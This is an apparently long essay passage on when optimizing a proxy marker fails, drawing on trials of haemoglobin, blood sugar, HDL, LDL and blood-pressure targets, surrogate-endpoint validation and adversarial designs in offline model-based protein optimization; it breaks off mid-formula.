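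Studies of fluoride in drinking water disagree about hip fractures. In *Community water fluoridation, bone mineral density, and fractures*, older women who had always had fluoridated water had slightly denser hips and spines, and 31% fewer hip fractures. In a Swedish study, *Fluoride in Drinking Water, Diet, and Urine* (2021), the third of women who consumed the most fluoride also had slightly denser bones, but they broke their hips at 1.59 times the rate of the third who consumed the least. Neither study was randomized, so other differences between the women could explain either result.

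### Haemoglobin in kidney disease

Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. Failing kidneys make too little erythropoietin, the hormone that prompts the body to produce red cells, so people with kidney disease often become anaemic. Teehan and Benz (2011), in *An Update on the Controversies in Anemia Management in Chronic Kidney Disease*, cite an analysis of four large cohorts in which kidney patients with anaemia had a hazard ratio of 1.51 for cardiovascular problems compared with those without it.

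Since the 1980s, doctors have been able to raise haemoglobin with artificial versions of the hormone. Early studies found that patients had more energy and could do more, and it seemed natural to ask whether bringing haemoglobin all the way up to normal would also protect the heart. Three large trials tested this in patients who were not yet on dialysis. Their main outcomes combined deaths with heart attacks, strokes and similar events, or counted cardiovascular events alone:

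| Trial | Patients | Higher target (g/dL) | Lower target (g/dL) | Hazard ratio, higher against lower (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CHOIR | 1,432 | 13.5 | 11.3 | 1.34 (1.03–1.74) |
| CREATE | 603 | 13–15 | 10.5–11.5 | 1.28 (0.88–1.89) |
| TREAT | 4,038 | about 13 | placebo, with the drug if below 9 | 1.05 (0.94–1.17) |

The organizers of CHOIR stopped the trial early, when they saw almost no chance that the higher target would prove better. By then, 125 patients in the higher-target group and 97 in the lower-target group had died or had a heart attack, a stroke or a hospital stay for heart failure.

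CREATE's published hazard ratio of 0.78 is easy to misread. *Evaluating Darbepoetin Treatment Strategies for Managing Anaemia in Haemodialysis Patients* (Birnie, Caskey and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a contrast with CHOIR. But Teehan and Benz report 58 events with the higher target and 47 with the lower one, in groups of almost equal size, so the ratio must compare the lower target with the higher. The table gives the inverse ratio, which compares the higher target with the lower. CREATE's result is in the same direction as CHOIR's, although the trial was too small to rule out chance.

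TREAT, in which all the patients had diabetes, found almost no difference in its combined outcome. But 5% of the treated group had a stroke, compared with 2.6% of the placebo group (hazard ratio 1.92), or about one extra stroke for every 42 people treated. Among other benefits, fewer treated patients needed a blood transfusion (15%, compared with 25% of the placebo group).

The higher haemoglobin targets, such as 13.5, were ordinary values for healthy people. The World Health Organization counts men as anaemic below 13 and most women below 12. These values were unusual only in combination with failing kidneys and a large dose of the drug. This makes it less likely that higher haemoglobin simply becomes harmful above some level, though a level that is safe for healthy people may still be dangerous for people with damaged blood vessels.

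Reversal has a plausible mechanism, since more red cells make blood thicker. Teehan and Benz also mention a study in which raising haemoglobin made patients stop bleeding sooner. They list this as a benefit, but blood that clots more readily could also cause more strokes.

The evidence for a side effect comes from the doses patients received. According to Birnie and colleagues, patients with higher targets typically received two to three times as much of the drug as patients with lower targets. High doses might cause clots and raise blood pressure, although blood pressure did not differ noticeably between the groups in TREAT. In a later analysis of CHOIR, patients who took high doses did worse, as did patients who failed to reach their target.

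But doctors raise the dose when a patient's haemoglobin does not respond, and a poor response can be a sign of inflammation or heart disease. Patients on high doses may therefore die more often because they were sicker to begin with. The trials assigned haemoglobin targets at random, but not doses, so they cannot show whether the high doses themselves contributed to the deaths.

Birnie and colleagues studied the records of 8,628 British dialysis patients between 2004 and 2016 using target trial emulation, which imitates a randomized trial with existing data. They copied each patient's record and assigned one copy to each of two haemoglobin targets. They followed each copy until the patient's actual dose no longer fitted the rules for that target. To make up for the copies that dropped out, they gave more weight to the remaining patients who resembled them. They capped the dose and left out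 patients who responded very poorly to the drug.

Over eight months, a haemoglobin target of 10.5–12.5 g/dL had a hazard ratio for death of 0.92 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.12) compared with a target of 9.5–11.5 g/dL. That is reassuring, but the two strategies produced similar haemoglobin levels, with averages only about 0.3 g/dL apart by the fifth month.

For a haemoglobin target of 12.5–14.5 g/dL, the hazard ratio was 1.20, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.54. This estimate is fragile because few doctors treated patients that way, and only 8% of the copies assigned to the high target were still in the analysis at the end. As a result, a handful of patients had very large weights. Birnie and colleagues had to limit the largest 1% of weights to get a stable result, and when they limited the largest 10% instead, the hazard ratio fell to 1.03. Average haemoglobin reached only 11.9 g/dL, which is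 below the target range.

The study is therefore consistent with the trials but adds little evidence that high haemoglobin is dangerous. It also cannot separate the effect of high haemoglobin from the effect of the drug, because the patients with the highest target again received the largest doses.

The PIVOTAL trial came closer to doing so. It gave one group of dialysis patients generous doses of iron, which the body needs to make haemoglobin. These patients needed less of the hormone drug than the other group and did better. This is consistent with the drug having a side effect, although the iron may have helped in some other way. A side effect seems more likely, but the evidence does not rule out a reversal. Birnie and colleagues think new randomized trials are unlikely.

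Both explanations support a moderate target, so doctors can set one before the question is settled. The British guideline by Mikhail, Brown and colleagues (2017), *Renal association clinical practice guideline on Anaemia of Chronic Kidney Disease*, suggests a haemoglobin level of 10–12 g/dL for adults who take these drugs, and an international guideline of 2026 recommends staying below 11.5 g/dL.

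### Blood sugar in type 2 diabetes

Doctors track blood sugar with a test called A1C, which measures the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached and reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. In observational studies, each extra percentage point of A1C was associated with a 15–20% higher cardiovascular risk, according to *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality* (Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues, 2010).

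The ACCORD trial (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes) tested whether bringing A1C down to normal would prevent heart attacks and strokes. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports its results. The 10,251 patients had a median A1C of 8.1% and either had cardiovascular disease or were at high risk of it. Half received intensive treatment with a target A1C below 6%, and half received standard treatment with a target of 7.0–7.9%. Their doctors could use any approved drugs. After a year, the median A1C was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group.

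The treatment improved the marker, but 257 patients in the intensive group died, compared with 203 in the standard group, a hazard ratio of 1.22. The organizers stopped the intensive treatment after an average of three and a half years, by which time there had been about one extra death for every 95 patients who received it. The main outcome, which combined cardiovascular deaths with non-fatal heart attacks and strokes, was slightly less common in the intensive group, but the difference could be due to chance.

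Riddle and colleagues found that in the intensive group, the risk of death rose steadily as average A1C went from 6% to 9%, with each extra point associated with a 66% higher risk. In the standard group, each extra point was associated with only a 14% higher risk, which could be chance. Intensive treatment appeared more dangerous than standard treatment only for patients whose average A1C stayed above 7% despite the treatment. If very low blood sugar were the cause, we would instead expect most of the extra deaths among the patients who reached the lowest A1C.

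That is strong but not conclusive evidence against a simple reversal. The trial randomly assigned patients to an A1C target, but did not determine the A1C they achieved. Patients who reach a low A1C may be healthier or better at taking their medicines. If a low A1C raised the risk of death by 20%, but the patients able to reach it would otherwise have a 40% lower risk than the rest, they would still die 28% less often (0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72), and the comparison would not reveal the harm. Riddle and colleagues adjusted for many differences between patients, but they warn that events after the start of the trial could have influenced the results, and that they had not planned the analysis before treatment began.

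Hypoglycaemia, a dangerous drop in blood sugar, is an obvious candidate for a side effect, and it was more common under intensive treatment. An A1C reading can miss it because the average can look healthy while blood sugar swings up and down. But few deaths in ACCORD were attributable to hypoglycaemia, according to a summary by the New England Journal of Medicine. *Different levels of hypoglycemia in patients with type 2 diabetes* found that among patients who had a severe episode, those on standard treatment died at a higher rate than those on intensive treatment.

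The drugs are another possible cause. In *ACCORD*, a summary of the trial's five-year results, Wilson notes that almost half of the intensive group were taking three or more kinds of diabetes pill, and asks whether some combination was to blame. Many patients also gained more than 10 kg. Nobody has shown that any one of these caused the deaths.

The excess deaths in ACCORD could also be luck. The statistician John Lachin has argued for this view, and Diabetes on the Net, a site for healthcare professionals, calls his argument cogent. If the two treatments were equally safe, about one trial in 25 would still produce a difference in deaths as large as ACCORD's. Wiki Journal Club points out that a similar trial, ADVANCE, found no increase in deaths.

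But chance is a less plausible explanation for the cardiovascular deaths. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2016) reports a hazard ratio of 1.49 for these deaths during the intensive treatment (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.87). Over the full nine years, total deaths no longer differed clearly between the groups, but the hazard ratio for cardiovascular deaths was still 1.20.

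The best interpretation of ACCORD is therefore that something about the intensive treatment harmed patients who responded poorly to it, and that low blood sugar itself was probably not the cause. As with haemoglobin, the target was a value that is normal in healthy people. A patient who needs four drugs to reach an A1C of 6% has the same marker value as someone who has it without treatment, but the people in whom that value meant low risk were typically like the untreated person.

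### HDL cholesterol

High-density lipoprotein (HDL) is a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood. People with low HDL have more heart disease, and HDL became known as "good" cholesterol. Doctors built this link into their risk formulas. In a widely used American calculator, an HDL level of at least 60 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) cancels out one risk factor (Rodriguez, 2021, *High HDL-Cholesterol Paradox*).

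Large cohorts later showed that the relation does not continue upwards. Rodriguez reviews a Danish analysis of 116,508 people. Ryu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Extremely high HDL cholesterol paradoxically increases the risk of all-cause mortality*, studied 114,595 Koreans without diabetes. Both found U-shaped curves, with more deaths at either end than in the middle:

| Group | Low HDL (mg/dL) | Hazard ratio for death | Very high HDL (mg/dL) | Hazard ratio for death |
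| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Danish men | below 39 | 1.27 | 116 or more | 2.06 |
| Danish women | below 39 | 1.78 | 135 or more | 1.68 |
| Korean men | below 40 | 1.22 | above 80 | 1.31 |

Among Korean women, Ryu and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths at high HDL.

These results look like a reversal, and they come from many more people than the fluoride trial. But nobody assigned these people to their HDL levels, so those at the top may differ from the rest in other ways. One difference is alcohol, which raises HDL. In the Korean study, 88% of the men above 80 mg/dL were drinkers, compared with 74% of the men in the middle group. Before adjustment, the men with very high HDL had a hazard ratio of 1.76. Adjusting for age and body mass index reduced it to 1.42, and adding drinking, smoking, blood pressure and other factors reduced it to 1.31, with a 95% interval that starts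 at 1.01. Only 60 men in that group died. The adjustments removed most of their excess risk, and better data on drinking might remove the rest.

The causes of death also don't fit well with the idea that too much HDL damages the heart. Rodriguez describes a study of 631,762 people in Ontario, in which men with HDL above 90 mg/dL had a hazard ratio of 1.72 for deaths from causes other than cancer and cardiovascular disease, but no significant rise in cardiovascular deaths. In Denmark, cardiovascular deaths rose at extreme HDL levels, but heart attacks and strokes did not rise significantly.

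Genetic studies offer a cleaner test, called Mendelian randomization, because people inherit gene variants more or less at random. If HDL protects the heart, people born with variants that raise it should have fewer heart attacks. Rodriguez reports that researchers tested one such variant in 20,913 heart attack patients and 95,407 other people, then a score based on 14 variants in a smaller group. Neither was associated with a significantly lower risk of heart attack, which suggests that HDL accompanies good health over most of its range without causing it.

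Genetic evidence also suggests why HDL might be especially misleading at very high levels. A rare variant in SCARB1, a gene that helps cells take up the fats that HDL carries, is associated with higher HDL and more heart attacks. Carriers may have high HDL because their bodies have trouble clearing it. They would be rare in the general population but make up a larger share of people with extreme HDL, just as gigantism is rare among tall men but common among the tallest on record. In that case, a very high reading would be a warning sign even though HDL itself does no harm.

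Drug companies had already developed drugs to raise HDL, assuming that HDL itself protects against heart disease. These drugs block CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL. The first to reach a large trial, torcetrapib, raised HDL, but more patients died on it than in the control group, and the organizers stopped the trial early. Rodriguez calls the results of trials of later CETP blockers failures or underwhelming, and most of the companies gave up on HDL.

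If HDL has no effect on heart disease, that explains why raising it brought so little benefit, but torcetrapib must have caused the extra deaths in some other way. The most likely explanation is a side effect, since the drug also raised blood pressure. It is harder to argue that HDL itself becomes harmful at high levels, because the genetic studies found no sign that it affects the heart at ordinary levels.

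## Medical markers that held at extremes, and how markers are tested

Low-density lipoprotein (LDL), like HDL, carries cholesterol in the blood, but LDL leaves some of it in artery walls. The deposits can narrow an artery, or burst and block it, which causes a heart attack. Drugs have lowered LDL far below ordinary levels, and patients have still benefited.

### LDL cholesterol at very low levels

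Mhaimeed, Burney and colleagues (2024) report in *The importance of LDL-C lowering in atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease prevention* that the average American adult has an LDL level of 110 mg/dL. They list eight trials of statins, drugs that make the liver produce less cholesterol. In these trials, LDL fell by 24–50%, and the main outcome of each trial, such as death or a heart attack, became 13–44% less common. Overall, they associate each 1 mmol/L (39 mg/dL) drop in LDL with 20–25% fewer cardiovascular events.

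PCSK9 inhibitors lower LDL much further. PCSK9 is a protein that breaks down the receptors the liver uses to remove LDL from the blood, so blocking it leaves more receptors in place. In the FOURIER trial, people with diseased arteries who were already taking statins received one of these drugs, evolocumab. CRTonline (2022) reports that their median LDL fell from 2.4 to 0.78 mmol/L (roughly 90 to 30 mg/dL).

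*Optimal Medical Therapy Targeting Lipids and Inflammation for Secondary Prevention* reports that the trial followed 27,564 patients for a median of 2.2 years. In that time, 9.8% of the evolocumab group had a heart attack, a stroke or another event in the main outcome, compared with 11.3% of the placebo group. The hazard ratio was 0.85 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.92).

Evolocumab prevented 15% of events, which is less than the statin trials would suggest. It lowered LDL by 59% compared with placebo, or about 1.4 mmol/L, according to *The effect of PCSK9 inhibitors on cardiovascular outcomes in diabetic patients*. At the statin rate, that reduction should have prevented 27–33% of events. Deaths did not fall. Lowering LDL may help less when it is already low, but arteries may also need more than two years to respond.

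Longer studies give some support to the second explanation. In an extension of FOURIER, patients who had started evolocumab earlier had 23% fewer cardiovascular deaths (Medicom, *Long-term therapy with evolocumab associated with lower CV mortality*). A newer trial, VESALIUS-CV, followed patients who had atherosclerosis or diabetes but had never had a heart attack or stroke. The median follow-up was 4.6 years (American College of Cardiology, *Effect of Evolocumab in Patients at High Cardiovascular Risk*, 2025). *Evolocumab in Patients without a Previous Myocardial Infarction or Stroke* (Bohula, Marston and colleagues, 2025) reports that the drug reduced coronary deaths, heart attacks and strokes by 25%. It reduced a broader outcome, which also counted procedures to reopen arteries and so was closer to FOURIER's, by 19%. Time therefore probably explains part of the shortfall, though the benefit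 per unit of LDL reduction may still shrink at low levels.

In November 2026 Novartis announced that inclisiran, which stops the body from making PCSK9, had also reduced cardiovascular events in ORION-4, a trial of 16,124 patients. HCPLive's *Inclisiran Reduces Cardiovascular Events in ORION-4 Outcomes Trial* (2026) notes that the company has not yet published the size of the effect.

Doctors had reason to worry about very low LDL, because the body uses cholesterol to build cell membranes and hormones. Machanahalli Balakrishna, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Efficacy of Achieving Very Low LDL Cholesterol Concentrations*, combined six trials of PCSK9 inhibitors with 52,951 patients. They compared the 11,209 patients whose LDL fell below 40 mg/dL with those whose LDL stayed higher:

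| Outcome | Odds ratio, very low LDL against higher (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 0.77 (0.67–0.89) |
| Problems with memory or thinking | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) |
| Diabetes | 1.11 (0.98–1.25) |
| Cataract | 1.22 (0.71–2.10) |
| Cancer | 1.01 (0.81–1.27) |

This comparison has the same weakness as the one between ACCORD patients who reached different A1C levels, because the trials did not assign those levels at random. The median follow-up was also only 1.7 years, which is a short time to detect cancer or dementia.

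Machanahalli Balakrishna and colleagues conclude that PCSK9 inhibitors do not cause diabetes, whereas statins raise the risk by 9–12%. But their own estimate for PCSK9 inhibitors is an 11% increase, so it cannot rule out an effect as large as that of statins. The FOURIER trial is better evidence that the drugs do not cause diabetes, because its randomly assigned groups did not differ in new cases. Machanahalli Balakrishna and colleagues also cite EBBINGHAUS, a study in which more than half of 1,204 patients reached an LDL below 25 mg/dL with no change in their results on tests of memory and thinking. Genetic studies also found no extra dementia among people born with variants that keep LDL low.

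The trials therefore show that lowering LDL to about 30 mg/dL does more good than harm. The evidence for going lower is weaker because it comes from patients who were not assigned to a lower level. In FOURIER and its extension, patients whose LDL stayed below 20 mg/dL had better outcomes and no more side effects for up to 8.6 years, according to Pharmacy Times' *Study Shows Improved Outcomes With Evolocumab in Adults With Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*.

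### Blood pressure and the J-shaped curve

High blood pressure damages arteries, and people with higher pressure die of heart disease and stroke more often. But many observational studies of patients found more deaths at the lowest pressures too, so a graph of deaths against pressure was shaped like a J. Some doctors concluded that treatment could push pressure too low. There must be a point below which pressure is too low for anyone, because blood has to reach the brain and kidneys, but the curve may put that point in the wrong place.

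Illness can create a J-shaped curve even if lower pressure is better for everyone. Heart failure and advanced cancer, for example, can lower blood pressure and also make death more likely. Suppose that systolic pressure, the peak with each heartbeat, averages 140 mmHg among healthy older people, with a standard deviation of 15. Each extra 10 mmHg raises anyone's risk of death by 20%. One person in 20 has an illness that lowers pressure by 20 mmHg and makes death five times as likely at any given pressure. The five-year risks might then be:

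| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | Share who are ill | Risk of death if healthy | Average risk at that pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 43% | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| 110 | 24% | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| 120 | 11% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| 130 | 5% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| 140 | 2% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| 160 | 0.4% | 7.2% | 7.3% |

A harmless drug that lowered everyone's blood pressure by 10 mmHg would cut everyone's risk by a sixth, even for people who started at 100. A researcher who saw only the last column would instead place the safest pressure at about 125 and warn against going below it. Adjusting for known illnesses would help, but some illnesses lower blood pressure before anyone diagnoses them.

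The SPRINT trial, published in 2015, randomly assigned 9,361 people at high cardiovascular risk to a systolic blood pressure target below 120 or below 140 mmHg. After a year, the groups averaged about 121 and 136. The lower target reduced cardiovascular events by 25% and deaths by 27%, and the organizers ended the treatment comparison early. The lower target also caused more fainting and acute kidney injury.

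SPRINT excluded people with diabetes. ACCORD had already tested the same two targets in 4,733 people with diabetes and found 12% fewer events with the lower target, but the difference could have been due to chance. In 2024 a Chinese trial, BPROAD, tested the targets again in 12,821 people with diabetes, and the lower one clearly reduced events, by 21%. Another Chinese trial that year, ESPRIT, found a 12% reduction among 11,255 people with and without diabetes.

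If blood pressure has a turning point for patients like these, it is probably below about 120 mmHg. The trials do not show what would happen at 100. An apparent reversal can mislead doctors as much as an apparent trend. The trend in HDL led companies to develop drugs that did not help, and the J-shaped curve could have led doctors to leave patients at 140 when they would have done better at 120.

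### How researchers validate a surrogate endpoint

Outcome trials like these take years and thousands of patients, so researchers want to know in advance when they can use a change in a marker in place of the outcome. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, explain that validating a marker requires two kinds of association. Patients with better marker values should have better outcomes, and treatments that improve the marker more should improve the outcome more. HDL meets the first requirement but not the second.

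The statistician Ross Prentice proposed formal criteria in 1989. The marker must affect the outcome, the treatment's effect on the marker must change the average outcome, and the relation between marker and outcome must be the same in the treated and control groups. If T is the treatment, we can write the last condition as:

P(G | M, T) = P(G | M)

A marker passes this test if, once we know a patient's marker value, also knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us predict the outcome. The marker fails for a drug with a harmful side effect, because treated patients do worse than untreated patients with the same marker value.

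Manyara and colleagues consider the criteria important in concept but of limited use in practice. A trial can never prove that the treatment affects the outcome only through the marker. Matching patients on their marker values after treatment also undoes the randomization. For example, a treated patient with an LDL of 70 may have started at 140, while an untreated patient with an LDL of 70 has probably had a low level for years.

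A more practical method plots many trials on a graph, one point per trial, with the treatment's effect on the marker on the horizontal axis and its effect on the outcome on the vertical axis. Both effects come from randomized comparisons, so a marker that merely accompanies good health will not produce a slope. Researchers fit a line to the points and report the trial-level R², the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line explains.

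Blood pressure does well on this test. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants, in which strokes, heart failure and deaths fell in proportion to the reduction in systolic pressure. Many markers do worse. In a review of surrogates used in cancer trials, about half had a trial-level correlation with survival of 0.7 or less, and only 23% had a correlation of at least 0.85.

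The line also gives the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the marker from which we can predict a real benefit. Suppose that the logarithm of the hazard ratio falls by 0.25 for each mmol/L of LDL reduction, which matches 22% fewer events. Suppose also that 95% of new trials would land within 0.15 of the line, an invented figure. The predictions are then:

| LDL reduction (mmol/L) | Predicted hazard ratio | 95% prediction interval |
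| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.80–1.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.74–1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.67–0.90 |

The threshold is 0.6 mmol/L (0.15/0.25), the point at which the interval no longer includes harm. If the old trials had scattered twice as widely around the line, it would be 1.2 mmol/L.

### Why validation does not carry over to new drugs and levels

A prediction interval is accurate only if the new trial resembles the old ones. A new kind of drug may have effects that none of the earlier drugs had. Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, won approval in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. About ten years later, larger studies found that it did not reduce cardiovascular risk and led to more hospital stays for heart failure (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022, *Surrogate endpoints in trials*). Regulators still accept A1C, a measure of average blood sugar, as a surrogate for new diabetes drugs,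 according to *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* (Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2025).

The patients may differ too. Manyara and colleagues cite a heart failure trial whose designers had no suitable heart failure data on how much further patients would need to walk in six minutes for the improvement to matter. The designers based their threshold of 40 metres partly on trials in pulmonary arterial hypertension, a disease of the arteries in the lungs.

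As with the farmer's dose of fertilizer, a relationship that held in the range tested may not hold at more extreme levels of a marker. Standard formulas widen the prediction interval for effects on the marker larger than those in the old trials, but they still assume a linear relationship. The surrogate threshold effect is the minimum effect on the marker that predicts a benefit, and the method sets no maximum. Even for LDL, a marker that held at extremes, the benefit per unit of LDL reduction in the statin trials predicted about twice the benefit that FOURIER found in its first 2.2 years.

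Only 37 of 109 trial reports from 2005 and 2006 with a surrogate as the main outcome discussed whether the surrogate was valid. Ciani and colleagues also cite a comparison in which trials with surrogate outcomes found treatment effects about 46% larger (confidence interval 5% to 104%) than trials that measured outcomes important to patients.

The SPIRIT-Surrogate rules of 2024 add nine items to the standard checklist for trial protocols. Researchers should state that their main outcome is a surrogate, what it replaces, why they need one and which others they considered. They should present the evidence that it is valid for their treatment, disease and patients, or admit that they have none. They should also explain:

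- whether they chose the number of patients to detect a change in the marker large enough to predict a benefit
- how they plan to confirm the result on the real outcome
- whether the trial is large and long enough to reveal harms
- whether they will tell participants that the trial relies on a surrogate
- how other researchers can get the data.

Manyara and colleagues found no published protocol under which participants were told about the surrogate. A trial of the cancer drug venetoclax shows why the item on harms matters. The drug delayed the growth of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, but more patients died on it. The researchers discovered this because they had also recorded survival.

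A companion checklist, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (2024), covers reports of finished trials. It says researchers should interpret their results in light of how well the surrogate predicts the real outcome. Both checklists concern reporting and do not require anyone to run an outcome trial. The SPIRIT-Surrogate item on validity also does not specifically address whether the treatment will push the marker beyond the levels in earlier trials, which is the main concern in extremal Goodhart.

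### What the markers that held have in common

Whether a marker held at extremes seems to depend more on how patients reached the value than on how far it was from normal. Patients benefited from an LDL of 30 mg/dL, far below normal, while trials that aimed for normal haemoglobin or blood sugar did harm. Statins, PCSK9 inhibitors and inherited variants lower LDL in different ways, and all reduce heart disease, so the benefit is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one drug. People born with low LDL had also shown that the body can tolerate it for decades. Several classes of drug lower blood pressure and prevent strokes, although their effects on other diseases differ. By contrast, attempts to raise haemoglobin relied on one hormone, and inherited variants that raise HDL did not protect the heart.

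This pattern is based on a few well-known markers, and a recent trial suggests it may be unreliable. Genetic studies had linked heart disease to high levels of lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), a particle similar to LDL. Cardiologists widely expected pelacarsen, a drug that lowers Lp(a), to prevent heart attacks (Vohnoutka, 2026, *Cardiologists Expected This New Drug To Prevent Heart Attacks*). In a trial of more than 8,300 adults with cardiovascular disease, the drug lowered Lp(a) by 78% but did not delay heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths (American Heart Association, 2026, *Lp(a) HORIZON trial*). The treatment may have come too late to undo decades of damage, or Lp(a) may matter less than the genetic studies suggested. The researchers still advise everyone to have their Lp(a) measured, because a marker can help predict heart disease even if lowering it does not prevent the disease.

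## Designs that exploit errors in a learned model

A large enough drug trial can show that a marker misled doctors, because it measures what happens to patients. But engineers often have to look for a better protein, material or robot body without new experiments, using only a fixed set of past designs and the measured quality of each. Researchers call this problem offline model-based optimization. A surrogate model trained on these records predicts the quality of new designs in place of experiments. The goal G(s) is the real quality of a design s, and the proxy M(s) is the model's prediction of it.

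### Climbing the gradient of a learned model

The simplest method trains a neural network to make the average of (M(s) − G(s))² over the recorded designs as small as possible. It then starts from a good recorded design and repeatedly changes it in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest:

next s = s + η∇M(s)

In this method, called gradient ascent, ∇M(s) is the gradient, which lists how quickly the prediction rises with each feature of the design, and η sets the step size.

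Most combinations of features do not describe a working design. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) describes the valid designs as a thin sheet inside a much larger space. The records all lie on the sheet, so they give almost no information about how quality changes in directions that leave it.

Suppose a robot's leg has an upper part of length a and a lower part of length b, and its quality is:

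G = a + b − (a − b)²

Longer legs are better, but mismatched parts make the robot worse. In every recorded robot the two parts have the same length, somewhere between 0 and 1, so the quality is simply 2a. The model M = 3a − b predicts this perfectly. So does any other weighted sum whose weights add up to 2, and training can end at any of them, depending on its random starting point. If we climb from the best recorded robot with η = 0.02, we get:

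| Steps | Upper part | Lower part | Predicted quality | Real quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 0.94 | 2.6 | 2.06 |
| 10 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 1.76 |
| 50 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 12.0 | −12.00 |
| 60 | 4.60 | −0.20 | 14.0 | undefined |

After 60 steps the lower part has a negative length, so the robot cannot be built. The model would have shown no error in a test on held-out records.

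Trabucco and colleagues saw a similar pattern on realistic tasks. Gradient ascent did well when stopped after a carefully chosen number of steps, but the real quality of the designs fell soon after that point. An engineer working offline cannot pick the right moment to stop, because that requires measuring real quality along the way.

### The novelty dilemma

Staying close to the records would avoid this failure, but it would also rule out any large improvement. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) write in *Is novelty predictable?* that anyone who wants a property value that nobody has yet observed must consider designs away from the training data, which is "precisely where any learned model is least trustworthy".

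The dilemma is more serious when the engineer wants more novelty. Fannjiang and Listgarten write mainly about proteins. A protein that melts at a temperature one degree higher than its relatives is only slightly novel. Learned models are much less help in finding a radically novel protein, such as one that speeds up a reaction no known protein can speed up.

The model's training data may also measure only a proxy. Some experiments test hundreds of thousands of proteins at once, but only indirectly, for example by counting the cells that survive when survival depends on an enzyme. Other things also affect survival, so the counts are a proxy for how well the enzyme works, and an engineer who optimizes a model of them is optimizing a proxy for that proxy. Direct measurements avoid this problem but cover a few thousand proteins at most.

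### Proteins that failed in the laboratory

AlphaFold2 is a neural network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, used it to design proteins in which several identical chains join in a ring. They started from a random sequence and made random changes to it in search of a higher score. The score combined AlphaFold2's confidence in its prediction with the symmetry of the predicted shape. A few hundred steps were usually enough to produce a confident prediction.

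Wicky and colleagues chose 150 high-scoring designs and produced them in *E. coli*. Almost none of the proteins dissolved in useful amounts, and the median yield was 9 mg per litre of culture. Of the few that dissolved slightly, none had both the right number of chains and the expected internal structure. The researchers suspected that the search had produced adversarial sequences, which get a confident prediction but have unrealistic physical properties.

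To fix this, they kept the shapes but replaced the sequences, using a network called ProteinMPNN to generate 24 to 48 new ones for each shape. *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues, 2022) describes the network, which was trained on known protein structures to propose a sequence for a given shape. The team then used AlphaFold2 only to check whether the new sequences would fold as intended. Of 96 redesigned proteins, 71 dissolved in large amounts (Dauparas and colleagues count 73), and the median yield rose to 247 mg per litre. Fifty had roughly the right size, and a stricter test confirmed the right number of chains in at least 21. The team solved seven crystal structures, which differed from the designs by a median of only 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom.

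The shapes were therefore sound, and the problem was in the sequences. The new procedure differed from the old one in two ways, and the experiment does not separate their effects. It optimized AlphaFold2's score much less, with a few dozen separate checks instead of hundreds of steps that each built on the last. It also took its sequences from a network trained on real proteins.

ProteinMPNN, a network trained on known proteins, can generate sequences for shapes unlike any of them. Dauparas and colleagues found that it needed information from only the 32 to 48 nearest neighbours of each amino acid. A new shape can be made largely of neighbourhoods like those in known proteins, in which case the network does not have to extrapolate far.

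Other groups have had similar experiences. In *Carving out a Glycoside Hydrolase Active Site*, an enzyme design optimized in this way produced no detectable protein. Two sequences from the first round of redesign also produced none, but six of eight from later rounds produced detectable protein. *AlphaDesign*, a design method built on AlphaFold, also relies on redesigning the sequences.

A second network, RoseTTAFold, could have given some warning. It did not confidently predict the shapes of most of the original designs, but it did for almost all the redesigned ones. This check works only if the two networks make different errors. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) changed up to 40% of the amino acids in a set of 200 proteins, sometimes deliberately choosing changes that should destabilize them. AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same shapes. The paper's title, *Adversarial Sequence Mutations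 in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, indicates that ESMFold has a similar weakness, so agreement between these two predictors is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Conservative objective models

ProteinMPNN could draw on thousands of known protein structures, which most design problems lack. Trabucco and colleagues proposed a more general remedy, conservative objective models (COMs), which changes how the surrogate model learns. During training, the procedure repeats these steps:

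1. Take a recorded design and improve it by 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current model. The result is the kind of design that an optimizer would find, and the model probably overrates it.
2. Adjust the model to lower its prediction for that design and raise its predictions for the recorded designs, while still fitting the recorded measurements.

The model changes a little each time, so the next round finds different overrated designs. Training minimizes this loss:

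L = ½ × mean over D of (M(s) − G(s))² + α × [mean over μ of M(s) − mean over D of M(s)]

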